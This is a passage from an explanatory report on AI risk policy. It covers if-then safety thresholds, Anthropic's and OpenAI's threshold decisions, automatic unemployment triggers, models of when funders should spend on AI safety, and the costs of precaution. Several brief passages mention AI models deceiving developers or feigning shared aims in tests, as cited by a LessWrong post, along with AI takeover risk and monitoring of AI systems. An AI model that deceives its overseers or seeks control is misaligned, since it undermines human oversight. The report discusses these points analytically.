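The developer could also run a second test after an alarm. If the second test was as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, a second alarm would raise the chance from 47% to 88%. Two sets of questions drawn from the same textbooks would probably share errors, so the second test should be a different kind, such as a laboratory exercise. A sensible plan would delay the model's release while this slower test runs, and reserve longer delays for a second alarm.

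False alarms also accumulate. If an agency tests 12 safe models in a year and its errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Companies and ministers may then take the next alarm less seriously.

### What companies did when they reached their thresholds

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was an if-then commitment. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not follow its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

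Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the change replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also found its thresholds too ambiguous to serve as red lines. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company weakened none of its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap.

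Karnofsky anticipated the problem of competition. In 2024 he suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, releasing a company if a rival outside the commitment was close to building more capable models. With such a clause, outsiders would have known in advance when the promise might lapse. Anthropic instead changed its policy after others had relied on it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says this broke promises behind people's important decisions, and describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

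The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. According to Anthropic, one of them gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records that the company also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revisions can be improvements, since nobody knows in advance which measurements will prove useful. But if a developer can change a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders will struggle to tell an improvement from an excuse. Publishing the result under both the old and new thresholds would help them.

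Anthropic reaches the research threshold if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, follows the company's statements through the documents for its stock-market listing. At the start of November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had.

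Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In August it had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. It thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the measurement error, so if a rule required no action at 1.97 and a great deal at 2, whether it triggered action would depend largely on chance.

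One good reason to count expected progress is that by the time test results show that research has accelerated, the company has already done the research. But outsiders can't check a forecast they aren't allowed to see, and METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from publicly discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Zinner also found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A trigger based on forecasts gives earlier warning than one based on observations, but it has a greater need for an independent reviewer.

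Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy by 19 November. Reaching the threshold did not require the company to stop. Its plans include recording all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*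 adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better.

The delay shows that a company can act without a binding promise. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted it from the policy, and the company alone will decide whether it has made enough progress to resume. A trigger should also include a condition for ending the action. Otherwise, the people who started it will have to decide under commercial pressure when to end it.

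OpenAI reached one of its own thresholds in September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. In response, it limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, but it still began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Under OpenAI's framework as Karnofsky described it in 2024, the company could continue to develop a model only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI has since revised the framework, but even the earlier wording might have allowed a restricted release if the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI itself would have judged whether they did.

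### Payments that start automatically

Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many smaller events. Layoffs usually build up this way, which makes it easier to wait for observed effects before acting, if help can start quickly.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with former officials, business leaders and other experts. It recommends emergency fiscal tools that would start when job losses crossed a threshold, so it also recommends that governments monitor the labour market in real time. The games did not test any particular threshold.

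The United States already has a scheme of this kind for ordinary recessions. Under its Extended Benefits programme, unemployed people can receive 13 more weeks of payments if the share of insured workers claiming benefits in their state averages at least 5% over 13 weeks. The share must also be at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years.

The comparison with previous years became a problem after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising, and in 2010 Congress let states compare it with three earlier years instead of two. Job losses from AI could last much longer than a recession. A trigger that depends only on an increase would end the payments while people were still out of work.

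The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler trigger in 2019. The government would send payments to individuals when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The indicator reached that threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. The cost of such a false alarm depends on who receives the money. Payments to the whole population would be expensive, whereas raising unemployment benefits would cost little if few people had lost their jobs.

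The national unemployment rate can also miss serious losses in one occupation. If AI eliminates a quarter of the jobs in an occupation that employs 1% of workers, national unemployment rises by at most a quarter of a percentage point, half of what Sahm's rule requires. Separate thresholds for occupations or regions would catch this, but more indicators would produce more false alarms.

The government can start temporary payments before it has proved that AI caused the layoffs, because laid-off workers need the money whatever the cause. It needs to know more before making the payments permanent. One useful indicator would be how many laid-off workers find a comparable job within a year, but that takes at least a year to measure. It therefore makes sense for temporary support to start automatically and for the legislature to decide on permanent support later.

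### Binding rules or judgement

Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI indicators should automatically trigger policy responses. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators to structure a continuing assessment, without committing to particular responses.

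The dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of research supports critics of tying action to observed events. But the milestones these critics mention are weaker evidence, because governments had not promised to do anything when AI reached them. The same history could just as well be evidence that officials who are free to decide whether to act tend not to.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. The obvious objection is that anyone who invents a 2020 commitment today can use hindsight to choose conditions that AI has already met. A model that deceives its developers in a test may also be unable to do much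 damage. Still, people get used to each new capability, and if a threshold has been written down, they at least have to explain why it no longer matters.

Amodei now wants legally binding rules. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, and Business Today reports that they include a power for regulators to stop the training or release of models that fail safety requirements. This is more consistent with Anthropic's change of policy in February than it may seem, because a company that stops alone gives its competitors an advantage, whereas a law also stops its domestic competitors. A law wouldn't stop foreign competitors, and WPXI cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

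One of his proposals, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, partly avoids the measurement problem. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait begins when training ends, which is easier to establish than whether research has doubled in speed, though someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to qualify. Fourteen days may be enough to find an obvious fault, but probably not to run a long laboratory study.

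Governments can also prepare responses without making them automatic. The newsletter Transformer describes a proposal from AI researchers for a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policies. Officials would still have to choose among the policies, but they wouldn't have to devise them during a crisis. The weakness is that no policy takes effect unless officials choose one.

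A law could reverse that default for a limited time. For example, an alarm could automatically stop a model's release for 60 days while an agency ran a different kind of test. The head of the agency could end the hold early or extend it, but would have to publish the reasons. If she did nothing, the hold would last the full 60 days. With the test in the earlier example, 53% of these holds would fall on models that had not crossed the threshold. That error rate would make the alarm a poor basis for a permanent ban, but it may be acceptable for a two-month hold while the agency checks the result.

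## How funders spend money over time and across arrival dates

A philanthropic fund can change how fast it spends without a new law or a trigger. It can spend its money on AI safety this year, or invest it and have more to spend later. If transformative AI arrives in the meantime, the savings may come too late to help.

Suppose a fund has 100 to spend over two periods, and whatever it saves in the first doubles by the second. Transformative AI arrives in the first period with probability q, and otherwise in the second. The good the fund does is proportional to the square root of everything it has spent by the time AI arrives, so doing twice as much good takes four times as much money. Spending from the first period still counts in the second because the research it paid for remains useful.

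If the fund spends x in the first period, its total spending is x if AI arrives early and x + 2(100 − x), or 200 − x, if AI arrives late. The expected good is therefore

q√x + (1 − q)√(200 − x)

As long as q is no more than 0.5, the best amount to spend in the first period is

x = 200q² ÷ (q² + (1 − q)²)

| Chance that AI arrives in the first period | Best first-period spend |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
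| 20% | 12 |
| 30% | 31 |
| 40% | 62 |
| 50% or more | 100 |

The amount the fund should spend now rises much faster than the probability of early arrival. If that probability doubles from 20% to 40%, the fund should spend five times as much. But a fund that spends the wrong amount may not lose much. At 20%, saving everything does only 3% less good than the best plan, and spending everything immediately does 14% less.

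The best amount to spend in the first period also depends on how fast savings grow and how long research stays useful. If savings grow by half instead of doubling, the best amount at a 20% chance rises from 12 to 33. If early research loses half its value by the second period, the best amount at a 40% chance falls from 62 to 30. A fund therefore has more reason to spend early on training researchers, who can move to new problems, than on studies of one model.

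### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much more detailed version. A single funder controls all the money that donors have set aside for reducing AI risk, and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research here means the ability to make an AGI go well, given full control over it. Influence means the degree of control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or policy.

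Three equations describe how money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time. Yearly spending is x on research and y on influence. The numbers are Cook's best guesses.

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Money grows at 20% a year at first, because new donors had been joining quickly, and the rate then falls towards 8.5%, roughly the historical return on American shares. Doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more new influence.

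Research goes out of date at 3% a year. Influence halves in less than three years, for example because another company takes the lead. Influence also gets more expensive as more people compete for it. The factor c, which represents how much influence the same spending buys, fell from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually falls to 0.02. But people who already have some influence find it easier to gain more, which the term I^0.3 represents.

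Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ is how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at very low values the scarcer one limits the result. Cook chooses 0.3, reasoning that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

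If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the probability that it goes well is

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A little preparation barely helps, further preparation helps a lot, and beyond a certain point more adds almost nothing. S₀ is the level of preparation that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the middle of the curve is.

The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

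U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the funder's timeline and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, which allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. At that rate, success in 2100 counts for about a fifth as much as success today.

### From 5% to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer solve the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case, and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the approximate average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

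| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

At the time, funders concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3% a year. The S-shaped curve explains why greater difficulty raises the best spending rate when the median forecast for AGI's arrival is 2030 and lowers it when the median is 2050. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparation achieves almost nothing. The funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part if AGI is close, but can save until it has enough money to get there if AGI is decades away.

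The best schedule does not always do much better than spending a constant 4% a year. It improves the result by about 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, by 15% with a 2040 median, and by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. A funder who expects AGI late and thinks safety is very hard could mostly ignore the question of when to spend.

Cook later replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and looked for simple schedules that do well across them. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are all far below 35%. They are based on few random samples, but they suit a funder who is unsure about nearly everything.

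The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The effect of some inputs is also hard to predict. Slower growth is a reason to spend more now in the toy fund but less in Cook and Corlouer's model, probably because a poorer funder in that model has to save for longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

They think the model's greatest weakness is that it leaves out safety research by everyone else. If universities, companies and governments do most of this research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, though delay is one of the main things a funder might hope to use influence to achieve.

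### When the money disappears

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, held $32.3 billion. They assumed that these donors would spend at least $4 billion of it on AI risk. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They published on 24 October 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

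Their own results give a rough idea of the damage. The discounted chance of success was about 32% with the full starting sum and 22% with half as much.

The original model also assumed that savings would grow at a known rate. Suppose instead that the toy fund has a one in four chance of losing all its savings between the two periods. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, the best first-period spend rises from 12 to 62. The fund should spend the same amount if its savings were safe and the chance of early arrival were 40%, because early arrival and lost savings both mean that only the money already spent does any good. A funder whose wealth depends on one company therefore has a reason to spend quickly even if it expects AI late, though it could also reduce its risk by selling some of the shares.

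### Last-minute spending and better forecasts

The funder might also get a warning shortly before AGI arrives. If the warning comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of its remaining money in that time, the expected result is 36% better than with no warning. If it comes a year ahead and the funder can spend 20%, the expected result is 56% better.

The amount of last-minute money matters less than these figures suggest. Cook assumes that doubling it produces only about 4% more research, since few people would have the skills and access to do useful work then. Most of the benefit comes from being able to respond at all, which requires a plan and people ready to carry it out. That may be why the prospect of a warning raises the best level of spending beforehand. But the model assumes the warning is always right. A funder acting on an alarm with a false-positive rate like the one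 in the biological weapons example would gain less, and might spend a fifth of its money on a false alarm.

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) uses the same model to estimate the value of better forecasts. He compares two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder that is almost certain of the later forecast improves its expected result by 40% if it becomes convinced of the earlier one and changes its spending to match. The reverse change in belief and spending improves the expected result by 20%.

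A funder that moves from 40% to 60% confidence in one of the forecasts gains almost nothing by revising its spending schedule. A funder that already has a broad timeline therefore has little reason to pay for slightly better forecasts, at least for setting a spending rate. Forecasting is most useful to funders who are very confident in a timeline that might be wrong.

### Patient giving

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for spending slowly. Most people would rather have a benefit today than in 50 years, so governments and ordinary donors tend to spend early. A patient philanthropist, who cares as much about people in 2100 as about people today, can invest while others spend, and help many more people later.

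If the good done each year grows with the logarithm of that year's spending, the best plan is to spend a constant share of the fund each year, equal to the discount rate. A patient philanthropist discounts only for risks, such as a catastrophe that makes the money useless. If those risks add up to 0.5% a year, the fund should spend 0.5% a year. With investment returns of 5% a year, the fund would be about 90 times larger after a century.

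The same rule favors spending quickly if transformative AI is likely to arrive soon. If it has a 6% chance of arriving each year and the money would be useless afterwards, the discount rate and the spending rate both rise to 6.5%. So patience is a reason to save only if the money will probably still be useful later.

Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a funder who can still put money to good use after AGI arrives, if anyone survives. The AGI is friendly if the funder has paid for enough safety research, and otherwise it kills everyone. Nobody knows how much research is enough. If the AGI is friendly, the funder can spend whatever is left on other good things, and the value of that spending grows with the logarithm of the amount.

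If the median arrival date for AGI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, the funder should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived.

That maximum of 5% is far below Cook and Corlouer's 35%. The models differ in several ways, but one of the most important is that Cook and Corlouer's gives no value to money left over when AGI arrives. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave it no value, and the best plan was then to spend a much larger share each decade, in some cases everything. Much of the disagreement about how fast to spend therefore comes from disagreement about what money will be worth after AGI. Dickens thinks leftover money could give a good future a head start or become nearly useless in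 a completely different economy.

### One funder among many

These models give a spending rate for all the money in the field, but each funder controls only part of it, so a funder's best rate depends on what the others spend and can differ from the field's. Suppose the toy fund's 100 belongs to several donors, one of whom has 10, and the chance of early arrival is 20%. Together they should spend about 12 in the first period. If the others are already spending 20, the small donor should save everything. If they are spending only 5, it should spend about 7 of its 10.

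This assumes the donors have the same aims and don't react to each other. But a large funder may cut its grant to an organisation when a smaller donor contributes, so the smaller donor in effect funds whatever the large funder does with the money it saves. A donor who thinks the field spends too slowly should therefore look for projects the large funders would not have paid for.

Money may not be the scarce resource. A commenter on Dickens's model thought that the field's largest funder set its pace of spending by how many good projects it could find, with little regard to timelines. If so, the question is how much of people's time should go to direct safety work rather than to training others and building organisations.

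In Cook and Corlouer's second model, the community's skills, people and trust grow if left alone but can be used up in a burst of direct work. The community should use up 5 to 10% of this capacity each year if the median AGI arrival date is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. A research group that expects AGI late should therefore spend most of its effort on building capacity, though this is hard to separate from direct work because students usually learn by doing real research.

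### Which arrival date to work on

Funders also have to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. A funder comparing two dates should multiply the probability of each by its leverage, which is the good that a unit of effort does if AI arrives on that date.

People who favour preparing for an early arrival usually argue that few others are doing so, and that a fast transition makes it more likely that AI systems take control from people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, accepts both points but adds another consideration. The value of preventing a takeover is

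reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

and the second part may also depend on the date.

Taylor and MacAskill compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They each estimate the chance of avoiding four ways the future could still go badly. The table lists Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second. Each estimate assumes no AI takeover and that the problems in the rows above have not occurred.

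| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by a tiny group | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough power for people with good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| Those people neither going astray nor failing to bargain with others | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

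On these figures, Taylor values the future about 30% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill about 50% more. They rate an early arrival lower mainly because a sudden leap in AI could let a few people seize power, and a late one lower because they think authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would be more likely to lead. The note gives Taylor's 2045 total as 14%, but her four estimates multiply to 16%. Using 16% narrows the advantage of 2035 over 2045 without changing the order.

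The estimates are fragile. Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of about three or four on the chance that people with good values will have enough power. They also say they might have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. But their general point that comparing dates only by how much risk one can remove leaves out half of the calculation does not depend on the numbers.

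Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of AI takeover by two percentage points if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but by only one if it arrives in 2035, and the future is worth 40% more if it arrives in 2035. The researcher then has more leverage in the 2027 case, by a ratio of 2 to 1.4. But if 2035 is twice as likely, the researcher should prepare for 2035, because the expected benefit is greater by a ratio of 2.8 to 2.

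### Different advice for researchers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill think work on preventing a takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. They advise researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately to focus on the early end of that range. If automation came that soon, these people would be scarce because there would be no time to train more.

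They advise funders to focus nearer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in two years, since new organisations need time to hire staff and learn what works. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years of that growth would multiply its resources by two to six. A slower transition might also give funders several years to pay for AI systems that do safety research under human control. A funder could then add thousands of capable workers without recruiting anyone.

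Taylor and MacAskill favour planning for AI that arrives more than ten years from now for people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups. Such work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and they think that outcome is more likely if AI arrives late. They aren't sure whether the work would also be more effective then. Safety researchers now have close contacts at leading companies, and they could lose that access if a government took control of AI development.

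Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighs similar considerations and leans slightly towards early dates, partly because people who wrongly prepare for an early arrival still have time to change plans, while people who wrongly prepare for a late one may not. He suggests planning around the 30th percentile of a timeline, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. On the invented wide forecast with a 2042 median, that would be about 2035. Delaney recognises that this is very simplistic and that a funder should weigh all the dates.

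A funder could divide its money across arrival dates in proportion to probability times leverage. This is the best split if money for one date does nothing for the others and its benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. Suppose the chances of early, middle and late arrival are 20%, 40% and 40%. With equal leverage, the funder would split a fund of 100 into 20, 40 and 40. If leverage is twice as high for early arrival and half as high for late arrival, the split becomes 40, 40 and 20. Revising estimates of leverage can therefore shift as much money as a large change in the forecast.

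### The case for slow projects

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. A one-in-five chance of being late, as with his book, is a small drawback if the project would otherwise be several times better than the next best option.

Some projects grow a lot over that sort of period. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these successes himself, so they show what a slow project can achieve but don't show what is typical.

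Ord also argues that direct work on AI safety is more valuable now because the field will probably get more attention later, and that this can matter more than the risk of a slow project being late. If work today is three times as valuable for this reason, a slow project with an 80% chance of being ready in time would have to do 3.75 times as much good as the quick alternative, instead of 1.25 times. Ord guesses that when the option that seems best before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once timelines are considered.

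He wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, but he thinks the smaller community already working on AI risk may have gone from hedging against one to betting on one. His advice is therefore about how that community divides its effort, and it leaves room for many people to work on urgent problems. He also recommends relying less on the politicians and companies that are powerful now, because others may have replaced them by 2035.

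A commenter on Ord's essay accepts that timelines should be broad, but argues that most people should still focus on early arrival. Less will have changed by then, so they can aim their work more precisely. An early arrival would also be riskier, so most kinds of safety work could achieve more. And work for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

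The commenter also expects AI sooner than Ord does, with a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated within five years. If automation by then made a five-year project useless, the project would keep half its expected value, compared with 80% on Ord's figures. The claim that urgent work remains useful is convincing for tests and research skills, which people can adapt to new systems, but less so for work such as a detailed plan for one company's next model. Many slow projects, such as a doctoral programme, can't be rushed later, so somebody has to start them before anyone knows whether there will be time to finish.

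### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

The largest funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that fitted its founders' ambition to spend down their fortune.

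A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate" its giving. Berger wrote that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. Grants for technical AI safety research had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

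Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* uses a broader count, which includes security and efforts to build up the field. On that count, commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August 2026 alone. These amounts are hard to compare with the rates in the models, because those rates are shares of the capital that donors intend for AI.

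The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for its faster spending. She and many experts now think transformative AI may come sooner. She also expects a lot of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be ready to use it. She argues that money today is worth more to them than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan. The faster spending is only partly a response to AI forecasts, because the second reason would apply even if timelines had not changed, and Coefficient Giving is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals.

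To spend faster, it has simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needs the active agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Even so, it says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, much as the comment on Dickens's model suggested.

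Coefficient Giving divides its effort among possible arrival dates in a way that roughly fits broad timelines. One team, led by Claire Zabel, plans for transformative AI within the next few years. Each of the other AI teams covers a subject and hedges across timelines.

### Preparing for a wave of money

Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, also wants to spend before the new money arrives, but on much smaller grants, typically below $150,000. He cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. He argues that too few organisations exist to use such sums well, and that many good ones start with a small grant. The fund began with about $1 million and was looking for more.

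In the toy fund, the prospect of outside money has only a modest effect. If other donors bring a further 200 in the second period, the best first-period spend at a 20% chance of early arrival rises from 12 to 24. Lundin's case is stronger than this suggests, because early spending in the toy fund doesn't make later money more useful. If a $25,000 grant today creates an organisation that can spend $5 million well in 2029, it may be worth making even if AI is certain to arrive late. But expected money can disappear quickly, as it did with FTX, and an organisation that grew in anticipation would then have to lay off staff.

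The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. The old fund is spending about three-quarters of its remaining money on existing applicants and other long-term projects, and the rest on starting its successor. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the old fund is closing because its managers had other work they thought more valuable, other funders now make similar grants, and unusual grants had become legally difficult. Short timelines are not the main reason. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, so donors who relied on these two funds have to choose where to give instead.

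Much of the expected money would come from people who own shares in AI companies. Taylor and MacAskill point out that these shares should be worth most if AI arrives early, and could crash if progress stalls or other companies overtake today's leaders. Donors would then have the most money when there was least time to spend it well, and would have less for slow projects if AI took long enough for those projects to succeed. A funder that follows their advice and prepares for 2035 therefore has a reason to move some of its savings out of AI shares now.

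## What it costs to prepare for a harm that does not come

Suppose the invented testing laboratory opens in 2030 and no dangerous model appears until 2050. At €50 million a year, it will have cost €1 billion to run by then. That sum would appear in the accounts, but the other drawbacks of preparing too early are harder to see. The examples in the table are also invented.

| Cost | Example | Who is likely to notice |
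|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Twenty years of running costs | Auditors |
| Work forgone | The laboratory's specialists could have protected hospitals from cyberattacks | Almost nobody |
| Rules that favour incumbents | Complying with a rule costs €2 million, which is 0.02% of one company's revenue and 40% of another's | Small companies, if they survive |
| Benefits delayed | A review holds back for six months a diagnostic system that would save 1,000 lives a year | Nobody, since the 500 patients cannot be identified |
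| Credibility lost | Ministers ignore the laboratory's next warning because the last one was wrong | The laboratory, when it next needs help |

Sarma and colleagues add that rules against sharing AI models openly can concentrate power in a few companies, and that badly designed restrictions can stop people using today's AI for defence. A precaution can therefore make people less safe, apart from any money it costs.

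### The asymmetry argument

A common argument for planning for an early arrival is that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. In Sarma and colleagues' version, a government that prepared in the 2020s for AI that came only in 2050 would merely have trained specialists and built testing capacity sooner than necessary, and both would have been useful anyway.

This argument compares the sizes of the two errors but leaves out how likely each one is. Suppose preparing for a harm that never comes costs 1, and failing to prepare for one that does come costs 20. If p is the probability of the harm, preparing is worthwhile when

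20p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 4.8%. If the less visible drawbacks raise the loss from unnecessary preparation from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 13%.

A government also faces many possible disasters at once. If it prepared for 50 of them, each with a 1% chance of happening, it would spend about 50 units of money to avoid losses of 10 units on average. Someone could still defend each programme by pointing out how much worse it would be to face that disaster unprepared.

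Sarma and colleagues favour robust measures. Bommasani and colleagues suggest counting only the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They also say that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, though they are unsure whether those people are.

### Three explanations for a quiet outcome

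If a government prepares and nothing happens, there are three possible explanations, and each gives a different verdict on the spending.

| Explanation | What happens to those who did not prepare | What investigators find |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation averted the harm | They suffer it | Faults or dangers that would have caused it |
| The harm was possible but did not occur | They escape | A real danger that did not develop |
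| The harm was never likely | They escape | Nothing capable of causing it on the feared scale |

Comparing people who prepared with people who did not can show whether preparation prevented the harm. But the comparison is fair only if both groups faced the same danger and the unprepared did not benefit from others' preparation, as unvaccinated people benefit when their neighbours are vaccinated.

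When a harm doesn't occur, planners can't easily tell whether it was ever likely. Suppose a planner thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the probability that the chance was 10% falls only from 50% to about 47%, because the disaster probably wouldn't have happened in either case. To tell the two cases apart, planners usually need evidence about how the harm would have come about, or evidence from many separate places where it could have happened.

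### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because early programmers often stored years as two digits, so their programs might read 2000 as 1900. American businesses and government spent an estimated $100 billion finding and fixing the fault, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). One estimate of worldwide spending was $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

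Very little also went wrong in countries that had done much less to prepare for Y2K. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points to Italy, where the official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. A British taskforce had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, compared Y2K spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. The resulting index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center knew of no serious national disruption to critical services in any country. If the repairs alone had prevented disaster, Bulgaria should have had far more trouble than Sweden.

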